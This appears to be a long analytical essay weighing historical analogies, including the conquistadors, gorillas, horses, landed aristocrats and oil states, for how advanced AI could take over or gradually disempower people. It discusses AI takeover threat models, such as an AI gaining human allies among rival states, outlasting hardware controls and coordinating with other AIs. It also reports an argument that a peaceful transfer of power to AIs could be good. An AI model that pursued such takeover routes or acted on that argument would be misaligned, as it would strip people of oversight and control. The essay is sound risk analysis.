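According to Townsend, the Tlaxcalans made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses. They and other allies stayed with him because they could also see that more Spaniards kept coming. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520, and three more early in 1521. By late April Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannons. Many allies withdrew after a Spanish defeat, but another ship then brought powder and crossbows, and in Cortés's account the allies returned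 immediately afterwards.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards were cut off from resupply and more or less completed the conquest without support from home. The Spanish state did contribute little, but private ships followed the expedition as news of it spread. Cortés led the first few hundred men from a society that could send more, across an ocean that the Aztecs could not cross. He had a tiny share of the world's power in 1519, but the share available to him grew as he succeeded.

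### Disease and the caveat Kokotajlo withdrew

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that the essay overlooked disease. Barnett thought smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell. He noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and suggested this was because Africans had immunity to the same diseases. If he is right, the American conquests are evidence about epidemics and provide little evidence about small technical leads.

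Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that it made less difference to the odds than people suppose. If a small force can defeat a society 10,000 times its size, and disease has killed 90% of that society, the remaining ratio is

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000

which is still astonishing. Barnett replied that a society that loses nine people in ten doesn't simply become a tenth as strong. Its chain of command collapses, and it may hardly be able to act at all. Kokotajlo thought that the true figure at the time of the conquests was nearer half, with later epidemics killing many more.

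Kokotajlo accepted part of the objection and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He had based the essay on Wikipedia articles, so he decided to check the conclusion by reading some history, starting with William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of Mexico and Peru. Before reading it, he published predictions of what he would conclude. One, held with 80% confidence, was that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease.

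The book persuaded him that this was correct. Smallpox had ravaged the Tlaxcalans as well as the Aztecs, and Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived. After reading three long histories in all, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been right.

His point about the Tlaxcalans is sound, but his point about Cortés's months in power is doubtful. Dominik Lukeš, replying to Kokotajlo, warned against relying on a historian of Prescott's time. The story that Cortés seized Moctezuma within a week and then governed through him comes from Cortés's own letters to the king. Townsend explains that Cortés had a legal reason to tell it. The king could annex only territory that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so Cortés had to claim that Moctezuma submitted before his people rebelled.

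Other evidence does not fit the story. One of Cortés's captains recalled that nobody went further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission, which would be odd if they ruled the city. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, just before the uprising. Cortés had therefore probably controlled Mexico only briefly, if at all, when smallpox reached it.

Cortés could also have had a chance above 10% and still have been likely to fail. Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes of the conquest, and thinks it would very likely have failed if any one of them had been missing. He and Kokotajlo could both be right. But a 10% chance of takeover would hardly reassure someone assessing the risk from AI.

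Historians have also changed how much weight they give to disease. The history website Bunk traces the emphasis on disease to the 1970s, when historians were looking for alternatives to stories of European superiority. It criticises accounts that blame microbes for mass deaths and play down centuries of warfare and theft. Disease may have mattered most after the victories, when it left both enemies and allies with fewer people to resist Spanish rule.

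### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected some readers to object that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. He had also predicted that a third case existed before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. He added that the conquistadors' successes were not a few exceptions among many failures.

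Restall, by contrast, states that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. The first attempts to conquer Yucatán and the northern mountains of Oaxaca failed, as did an expedition into the Amazon. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado also failed after sailing from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern Inca lands. Many of his people died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he arrived, a rival Spaniard had already founded a city there.

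Kokotajlo dates the completion of Albuquerque's plan to 1513, but that year Albuquerque also failed to take Aden, one of the main ports he wanted, which controlled the entrance to the Red Sea. He attacked in March with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese soldiers and 800 Indian ones, a larger force than usual. The defenders drove him off, and he never took the city. Portugal and Spain's Habsburg rulers also gained very little in North Africa, despite spending huge amounts of men and money there, according to Asian Review of Books.

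Failures like these do not refute the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they do lower the chance that any single attempt will succeed. Many unlikely attempts can still add up to a likely conquest. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The defenders have to win every time. In practice attempts are not independent, because defenders who survive the first one can learn from it.

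### Defenders who had time to learn

The Mapuche of southern Chile survived and learned from the Spanish. Lautaro, one of their leaders, had been captured as a boy and worked in the stables of the Spanish commander, Pedro de Valdivia. In 1553 he used what he had learned to destroy Valdivia's force at Tucapel, where all 55 Spaniards died. By 1558 a Mapuche squad was carrying firearms. Another victory in 1598 led to a general uprising, and the Spanish lost their settlements in the Mapuche heartland.

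The Mapuche also had no emperor for an invader to capture. Lukeš makes a similar point about the Maya, who were more fragmented and more resilient than the Aztecs. Their last independent city did not fall until 1697. Cortés and Pizarro succeeded against centralised empires, where holding the emperor hostage gave them leverage over the whole government and many subjects were glad to see that government fall.

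Japan had more warning, because Dutch traders told its government about the American warships before they arrived in 1853 to force the country open. Japanese opponents overthrew the old government in 1868, and the new Meiji state built a modern army and industry before any foreign power could conquer it. Kokotajlo suggests that Japan did not share the Aztecs' disadvantage in experience, though he thinks that Japan's unity or the Americans' more limited aims may have mattered more.

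Townsend rejects one scholar's suggestion that, with better luck, the Aztecs might have modernized as Japan did in the Meiji era. In Townsend's view, the technical gap was too wide. The Aztecs did try to adapt. Moctezuma had messengers in every town the Spaniards visited. Aztec warriors made longer spears to reach horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon, they had no ammunition and no one who could use it, so they sank it in the lake. They understood the new weapons quickly but couldn't make them, and they had only about two years. Japan already had skilled metalworkers and had been making guns since the sixteenth century.

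### The East India Company

Some conquerors took much longer and relied less on surprise. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, spent about 150 years as one of many traders in India. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, plotted against Bengal's ruler with Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army. At the Battle of Plassey, Clive's force of about 3,000 mostly Indian soldiers defeated an army of about 50,000, much of which Mir Jafar kept out of the fighting. The Company gained £2.5 million, and Mir Jafar became ruler of Bengal, owing the Company more than he could easily pay.

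In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used this money to hire more Indian soldiers, and it borrowed more from Indian bankers. Other rulers hired the Company's troops for protection, fell behind on the payments and gave up land to settle the debt. By the early nineteenth century, the Company had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

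Plassey supports Kokotajlo's case, since a small force with a slight technical lead again defeated a much larger one with the help of a local ally. But the Company had already traded in India for a century and a half, and it took decades more to gain control of most of the country. No new epidemic had weakened its opponents. India's rulers had known the Company for generations and often found it useful, and each bargain with it could seem sensible to the ruler who made it. They had far more time than Moctezuma to see the danger, but still failed to unite against the Company.

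### What could carry over to AI

Local allies and divided opponents are the easiest of these conquerors' advantages to imagine an AI having. States and companies already compete with one another, and some might accept help from an AI system they did not fully control if it gave them an advantage over a rival. The Tlaxcalans made a similar choice when they joined Cortés against the Aztecs. An AI could gain allies this way without persuading everyone or hiding its existence.

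AI systems might also learn quickly, and they would start with far more knowledge of people than Cortés had of Mexico. But Cortés had relevant experience that his opponents lacked, whereas nobody has yet taken over the world with AI or stopped an AI from doing so. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence could take the place of experience. People can test an AI system before giving it any power, which is an advantage Moctezuma lacked, although the tests are imperfect.

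Reinforcements are a harder condition for an AI to meet. Spain's ships came from ports the Aztecs could not reach, while an AI's chips and electricity come from places that people own and run. People could therefore withhold the hardware that new copies of the AI would need. That defence would be weaker if the AI's human allies controlled a large share of the hardware.

Disease is also an imperfect parallel. An AI would be immune in a sense, since software cannot catch smallpox, but the Spaniards brought their epidemics unintentionally, and nothing about AI would cause one by accident. An AI that still relied on people to run power stations and factories would also suffer if many of them fell ill. Barnett concluded that researchers should study pandemics as a danger in their own right, separately from the question of how large a lead an AI would need.

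Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating and thinks they could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another. In Mexico, a quarrel among the Spaniards gave the Aztecs an opportunity. According to Townsend, the Aztecs planned to exploit the arrival of a force sent to arrest Cortés, but its soldiers joined him before the Aztecs could act. Those soldiers shared a language and a religion with Cortés and stood to gain from his success. AI systems from rival developers might have less in common, and some might be more useful to people as allies.

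## The view that a more capable successor takes what others live on

Cortés and Pizarro wanted to rule the people they attacked, but most of the harm humans have done to gorillas was a side effect. Farmers, loggers and miners cleared forests for land, timber or ore, and the gorillas lost their habitat. Some people fear that advanced AI could harm us in the same way, without hating anyone, if it had other uses for the land and energy that keep us alive.

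### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. In a shorter version of the argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the prospect of advanced AIs "scary" because they would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans.

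AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* fills in some of the steps. With one more premise, the fourth below, which the argument needs but usually leaves unstated, it goes like this:

1. When people and other animals need the same land, people usually get it.
2. They get it because they are better at thinking.
3. AI will become better at thinking than people.
4. AI systems will seek resources that people need, and will care little about people.
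5. People will therefore lose control of the future, and perhaps the means of staying alive.

Carlsmith calls his own version "very far from airtight logic", and AI Impacts lists several objections to the second premise. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and calculators are better than people at arithmetic but do not control anything. Human dominance may also come less from individual brains than from culture, meaning the ability to communicate and store what others have learned. This last objection provides little reassurance, because AI models learn from the same stored knowledge and are easy to copy.

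The fourth premise is weaker. Gorillas had no say in how humans evolved, but people, as Carlsmith notes, get to build AI systems. Developers can try to make these systems care about people, and can test whether the attempt worked. The gorillas' history is evidence about what happens if developers fail.

### Why trade might not pay enough

A common reply is that AI systems would gain more by trading with people than by pushing them aside. This reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo made the principle famous in the nineteenth century, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates it with a horse and a tractor.

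| | Ploughing in a day | Haulage in a day | Haulage given up to plough one acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

Suppose the horse could trade, and received 8 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughed. It would be 3 ton-miles better off than if it did its own hauling. The tractor's owner would provide 8 ton-miles of haulage to save 10, a gain of 2. Both sides would benefit, even though the tractor is better at both jobs.

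Now suppose that a day's feed and care for the horse costs as much as 12 ton-miles of haulage. The horse earns only 8, and bargaining can't close the gap, because at any price above 10 the owner would do better to plough the acre with the tractor. The trade is still worth making on any day the horse is alive, but the horse's earnings don't cover its upkeep.

Ricardo also treats being left alone as the only alternative to trade. His two countries keep their land whether or not they trade, so his argument does not cover a stronger party that can take the land. Many Europeans profited from trade with Native Americans, but settlers often gained more by taking their land.

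### What happened to horses

For a long time, new technology was good for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as it could in a cart. Railways destroyed some of horses' jobs, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

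The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. Yearly estimates from the US Department of Agriculture show that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1918. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) continued the series to 1958.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average change per year since the previous row | The same change in animals |
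|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | | |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | +1.2% | +314,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | −2.7% | −633,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −2.7% | −465,000 |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | −6.0% | −670,000 |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | −10.0% | −554,000 |

According to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, the farm census in late 1959 counted 2.96 million of these animals, about 89% below the peak. The number of tractors had grown from about 85,000 in 1918 to 3.6 million in 1950.

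### Steady progress and sudden replacement

Andy Jones, in *Horses*, a short talk published in December 2025, used the replacement of horses by engines to describe what AI might do to human work. Jones argues that engines improved steadily but came to match horses suddenly. Steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, but this had no effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, Jones writes, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

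The dates are wrong. USDA's estimates show that the number of animals fell 59% between 1930 and 1950, and took four decades to fall about 90% from its peak. The number lost each year changed fairly little, so the decline looks steeper towards the end mainly because fewer animals were left.

Jones's general point holds up better in cities. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates that the number of horses kept off farms fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 82%. Most of these horses pulled or carried things, and motor vehicles could do nearly all of that work.

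Farm horses had more varied jobs, and tractors became able to do them one at a time. According to Olmstead and Rhode, early tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first that could do both. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Farmers who needed horses for even one of these jobs had to feed them all year, so they could not do without horses until a tractor could do all the jobs.

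The total also understates how soon farmers cut back on breeding. USDA counted 1.6 million colts under a year old in 1920 and 574,000 in 1930, a fall of 64% in a decade when the total number of horses and mules fell by 26%. Breeding recovered somewhat during the Depression, when farmers bought fewer tractors, but by 1952 there were only about 120,000 colts.

Farmers mainly kept the horses they had and stopped replacing them, so the popular image of horses going to the glue factory is misleading, at least for the first decades. By Csorba's figures, inspected slaughterhouses in 1940 killed only 6% as many horses and mules as disappeared from farms. The figure was between 36% and 49% in the 1950s, and most of the meat became food for dogs and cats.

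Jones's other example is chess, where steady progress really did produce a quick reversal. Chess ratings predict a player's average score, counting a draw as half a win, from the difference in rating, d:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 382 points above an opponent should score 90%, and the opponent 10%. Computers improved by about 50 points a year, so they needed about 15 years to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%, though Jones says ten. Their ratings rose without any large jump, so a successor can evidently overtake an incumbent quickly even when its own progress is continuous.

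Jones, one of the first researchers hired at Anthropic, also describes losing part of a job this way. In 2024, Jones and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later the staff were getting 80% fewer questions. This is one task at one company, and answering questions was only part of Jones's work. Farms kept using horses for decades for the tasks that tractors still did badly.

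### Feed, land and human time

The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, as horses disappeared. A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* asked why cheaper feed didn't save the horses, since a horse could still plough as much as ever. The author replied that feed was probably at most half the cost of keeping a horse, and that tractors had not made shelter, veterinary care or the farmer's time any cheaper.

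The farmer's time seems to have mattered a great deal. Olmstead and Rhode report that by 1944 American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after working animals than around 1920. In *farm technology adoption tractor edition*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk quotes a study that gives labour even more weight. According to that study, tractors kept improving, but horses became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose, because horses needed so much human labour.

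Horses also needed land. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American horses and mules used about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million by 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. As with the gorillas, the land that had supported the horses was worth more to people for something else.

People could face the same problem even if AI made most goods cheaper. Their wages would still have to cover food, housing and energy, which could become more expensive if AI systems and their owners bid for the same land and power.

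### Why people might do better than horses

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people will avoid the fate of horses. Engines were better than horses by roughly the same margin at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI's advantage over people, he argues, varies from job to job. If an AI can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, such as tractors, to produce more. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the income on things that other people make.

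The horse and tractor table supports the point about uneven advantages. The horse could earn at most 10 ton-miles for ploughing an acre, because the tractor was ten times better at hauling but only five times better at ploughing. If the tractor had been ten times better at both, the limit would have been 5 ton-miles, and the horse would have gained nothing from trade. But a larger gain from trade may not provide a living wage, and Tabarrok accepts that the goods people make could fall in price faster than their output rises. He thinks the worst case would be fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without making the economy much richer.

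In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a simple model shows how fast people's tools would have to improve. It adds together what people produce with equipment and what fully automated equipment produces:

total output = H × Lᵃ × K₁^(1−a) + R × K₂

L is human labour, K₁ is the equipment people use and K₂ is the automated equipment. H and R measure how productive the two methods are. As R rises, investors move money out of people's tools and into automation, which lowers wages unless H rises too. If a is two-thirds, a conventional value, then

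wage growth = 1.5 × growth of H − 0.5 × growth of R

In the model, wages hold steady if people's tools improve a third as fast as automation. If automation improves by 10% a year and people's tools by 2%, wages fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years, even though people become more productive every year. The model leaves out people's preference for work done by humans, and it assumes that automated equipment can produce everything people can.

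### The price of sunlight

Some optimists argue that space is so large that a very powerful AI would have no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky's answer is a calculation about sunlight. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it must leave a gap for the light that now reaches us. With Earth's radius R at about 6,400 km and its distance d from the Sun at about 150 million km, Earth intercepts

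πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault can easily afford to give you $77, but he won't do so just because he can afford it. You could offer to sell him something, but he would have to want it and be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere.

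The gap might have to be much larger than this, because Earth moves. Unless the collectors could steer out of the way, the AI would have to leave a thin band open along the whole of Earth's orbit. A later calculation put its share of the sphere around the Sun at

R ÷ d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

or 4 parts in 100,000. That is over 90,000 times the original price, and about $7 million of Arnault's fortune. Both calculations treat the Sun as a point. It is far wider than Earth, so the real gap would have to be wider still, although collectors further out could catch the light that missed us. The AI would also have to keep the collectors' waste heat away from Earth.

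Sunlight on this scale would matter only to an AI that had already built an enormous industry in space and wanted nearly all the energy available. Long before then, people could lose out to AI in competition for farmland, water or electricity. The calculation is useful mainly because it separates how much an AI would give up by sparing a resource from whether it would choose to spare it.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

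The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws a more hopeful conclusion from prices like these. An AI whose aims were mostly unlike ours might still care about people a little, and that could be enough for it to spare them. People similarly set aside national parks for animals that are of no practical use to them, though often on land that few people wanted.

Suppose an AI would use only a trillionth of its resources on us. The smaller gap takes 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, which is 450 times too much if the AI has only the Sun. A trillionth would be enough if the AI controlled the energy of 450 similar stars. The wider gap would take about 43 million stars, and the Milky Way has at least 100 billion. However, the AI would have to spare Earth while it was still building around our own Sun, when each delay might mean losing opportunities further away.

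One reader estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than enough to pay for the wider gap, but he chose where it went. A slightly generous AI might likewise direct its generosity elsewhere. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because people would be asking to keep what they already have. A closer parallel would be the former owner of a small company that Arnault took over and made hugely profitable, asking to keep receiving the $77 a year it used to earn.

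That is a more sympathetic request, and people do have an unusual claim on the AI systems they create. But an AI that cared slightly about people could still treat them in ways we would hate. It might preserve a few as curiosities, or alter them to suit its own idea of a happy human. There is also no reason its minor preferences should all be kind. Christiano's argument makes extinction less certain, but it doesn't show that people would have good lives or any control over them.

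### Species that need each other

Rivalry is only one kind of relationship between species. Bees pollinate the flowers they feed on, and people who raise cattle for food also protect them from predators. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism. It can last for millions of years even if neither species cares about the other, so it is more dependable than kindness as long as each has something the other needs.

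Horses and people had such a relationship until engines did the work more cheaply. Cattle fared better, at least in numbers. Olmstead and Rhode found that horses no longer needed some 80 million acres, most of it pasture, and that the pasture went mainly to dairy cows and beef cattle. Cattle kept their place because people still wanted milk and meat, which tractors could not produce, but people decided how the cattle lived and when they died.

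People have bargaining power with AI because they supply its hardware and electricity, and that power will shrink if machines take over the work. Horses, however, have survived losing their work to machines. Olmstead and Rhode cite a 1999 survey that found 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, and people presumably keep many of them for pleasure.

### Property law and the cost of force

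People, unlike gorillas and horses, can also make contracts. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument point out that workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires who have no special affection for them, and that several countries without armies live in peace. AI systems will start out in a world that already has courts and property. They could become rich within that system, and an AI that broke the rules would give other AIs reason to distrust it.

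In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales adds that even the side that wins by force suffers losses. People would fight back, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among other AI systems. An AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it.

This argument is strongest while people can still resist or offer something useful. If AI systems came to produce nearly everything and people lived on rents, dividends or taxes, the machines would gain by agreeing to stop the payments. They might not do so, either because each could be the next to lose its property, a concern that often restrains human owners, or because they could not trust one another. Property law also protects only those who own something, and it is unclear whether it would protect even them through decades of slow change. The East India Company's conquests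 are a reason for some caution, since the company gained much of its land through contracts that Indian rulers had signed.

### Whether powerful AI would leave people powerless

Bales mainly argues that AI gaining power does not automatically mean people lose it. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. Concluding that people would lose out requires a further argument.

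He considers two reasons an AI might want to control people: to use their labour and to stop them interfering. Both apply only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weak AI could not control people, and a very strong one would neither need their work nor fear their opposition. AI will probably pass through this zone if it improves gradually. If it skips the zone or passes through it quickly, the case for expecting deliberate domination is weaker.

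Gorillas, however, never had useful labour to offer or any chance of stopping the loggers, and they lost their forests anyway. Bales recognises that an AI could harm people this way too, by acquiring limited resources or making the world less hospitable. He thinks much depends on how far its goals extend. An AI asked for advice on a single share trade has little use for a continent's farmland, but one whose goal was to make as much money as possible, for as long as possible, could always use more land and energy. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of that kind, and concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

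## The view that people lose control by small steps

Bales considered AI systems that might want to dominate people. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control permanently even if no AI wanted that. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until people's wishes had little effect on what happened.

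### How control could slip away

Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think it may matter more that none of these systems can run without people. This is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human beings. The argument goes like this:

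1. Economies, cultures and states depend on people's work, attention and consent.
2. This dependence, together with deliberate controls such as voting, keeps them serving people.
3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
4. The dependence fades, and the deliberate controls weaken with it.
5. Losses in one system speed up losses in the others.
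6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

| | What it needs from people | How people steer it on purpose | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Strikes, boycotts, choice of products | Most jobs, and decisions about hiring and investment |
| Culture | Minds to create ideas and pass them on | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Writing, recommendation, companionship |
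| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials | Elections, protest | Producing taxable wealth, policing, drafting laws |

You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money because someone pays you to work. In the United States, household spending is about 70% of GDP and payment for labour is about 60%. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend unless they had another income, and few companies would worry about a boycott by people with little money.

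Voters could lose influence in a similar way. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to advise them, draft new laws and explain old ones.

Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers.

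The three systems' influence on one another can do harm as well as correct problems. States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. A company that saved money by replacing its workers could likewise lobby for the right to replace more. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit criticizes a shell game in which specialists in one system assume that another will solve the problem.

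People might be comfortable for much of this time. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people might have luxury apartments and cheap services for a long time. He said the frightening part would come later, when the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land or power scarce.

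*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) points out that the argument depends on how well these systems serve people now. In a country whose government already ignores most of its citizens, people would have less influence for AI to remove and fewer working institutions with which to resist it.

### Why earlier automation may be a poor guide

For two centuries people have worried that machines would take their jobs, and on the whole they have ended up richer. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that AI might be different, because it could learn new tasks as fast as displaced workers moved to them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and a calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to do. Displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, and often the machines made those tasks more valuable.

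Economists describe the difference in terms of complements and substitutes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) use the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to hold them. Accumulating hammers therefore made hands more valuable, which limited the share of the economy that hammer owners could capture. A hammer that needed no hand would be a substitute for hands rather than a complement, and would remove this limit.

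Restrepo (2025) models the long run of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As in Hanson's forecast, wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. People may still have jobs doing some inessential work, but they would be a tiny part of a huge economy and have little bargaining power.

Good wages in the meantime would not be very reassuring. In a simulation that Kulveit and his co-authors adapted from other economists, wages rise while AI is automating the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated the last. Similarly, farmers kept using horses until tractors could do nearly all of their work. This argument does not hold if AI stays bad at a large and valuable group of tasks, so the claim that this time is different depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which past automation can't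 settle.

### Landowners and kings

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes a historical case from the researcher Beren Millidge, the decline of the English landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the country's wealth and controlled Parliament. They were very well placed to own the factories and railways too, but owning land did not guarantee them a share of industrial capital, and within about 150 years they had lost their dominance to people who had started with much less.

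Many British landowners profited from the Industrial Revolution, even though the aristocracy eventually lost power. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester, and many others collected royalties on coal or rent from growing cities. Farm rents held up fairly well until cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. The aristocracy lost power to voters as well as to industrialists. The House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911, and by then Parliament had given the vote to most working men.

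This fits the theory rather well, since influence moved towards people whose money and work the new economy needed. It is less clear that the landowners suffered. Duvenaud believes they became slightly poorer in absolute terms, but some families remained extremely rich. The Grosvenors still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, argued that losing influence did not necessarily make the aristocrats worse off and that most other people gained. He thinks a peaceful shift of power to AIs could be good in the same way, particularly if AIs have interests that matter morally.

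Duvenaud also mentions kings, who once had great power and are now often figureheads. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name. The king has almost no say in how the government spends that money, so income can belong on paper to someone who doesn't control it.

But kings resisted before they gave up their power. A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, pointed out that Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed after resisting his assembly. Later British kings, with these examples in mind, gave up their remaining powers politely. The reader concluded that the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders. This history is good evidence that rulers can keep their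 titles after losing their power, but poor evidence that they lose power without a fight.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil producers are the usual examples. A government that can sell oil needs to tax people less, so people have less to withhold from it. It can also use the revenue to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, every government might be in this position.

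The record of oil-rich states varies. In Equatorial Guinea, oil has enriched the ruling family while much of the population has stayed poor. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, but in 2024 the emir suspended their parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

Oil money evidently doesn't force a government to neglect its people, and the institutions a country had before the oil seem to matter. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still taxes its citizens and relies on their work. Even the harshest oil state needs people to guard its rulers and run its wells. These cases therefore show how governments act when they need citizens less, but not how they would act if they didn't need them at all.

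### Soldiers, workers and slaves

Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well over the last two or three centuries because "they've needed us". He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political rights had better armies and more productive economies, so others had to copy them or fall behind. In his view, democracy was more a competitive advantage than a moral discovery, and it could disappear once it stops giving states that advantage.

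The history of slavery and serfdom suggests he is wrong to add that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". Caribbean sugar planters depended on enslaved workers, and many found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep existing ones alive. Russian serfs grew the country's food and filled its army, but remained serfs until 1861. Being needed protects people when they can refuse to cooperate and are expensive to replace.

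Schools are also weaker evidence than they appear. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that states built them partly because they needed educated workers, and cite an article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues that governments expanded primary schooling after outbreaks of internal violence, to teach children to obey. These governments needed their people to be obedient, which is hardly a reason to give them more power.

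Much of the warning still applies after this correction to the history, because AI could make almost everyone cheap to replace. More hopeful evidence is that states support people they don't need. One reader of Kulveit's post on shell games asked why modern economies keep so many people who produce nothing. Britain, for example, began paying state pensions in 1909 to people over 70, few of whom could fight or do much work. Another reader answered that people who work care about relatives who don't. Pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to grow old. If no one's work were needed, nobody with economic leverage would have these reasons to defend everyone else, unless AI systems or their owners cared about them.

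### Whether owning capital would protect people

One reply is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI advisers could invest the owners' money as skilfully as anyone. If AIs did earn wages, competition among copies would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. The AIs could then save little, and governments could tax what they did save. Davidson accepts that wealth would become very concentrated, but thinks that falls well short of all humanity losing power.

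Trammell and Patel expect full automation to leave ownership with the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), notes that this debate mixes separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel's forecast is almost the opposite of the landowners' story, in which new wealth overtook old.

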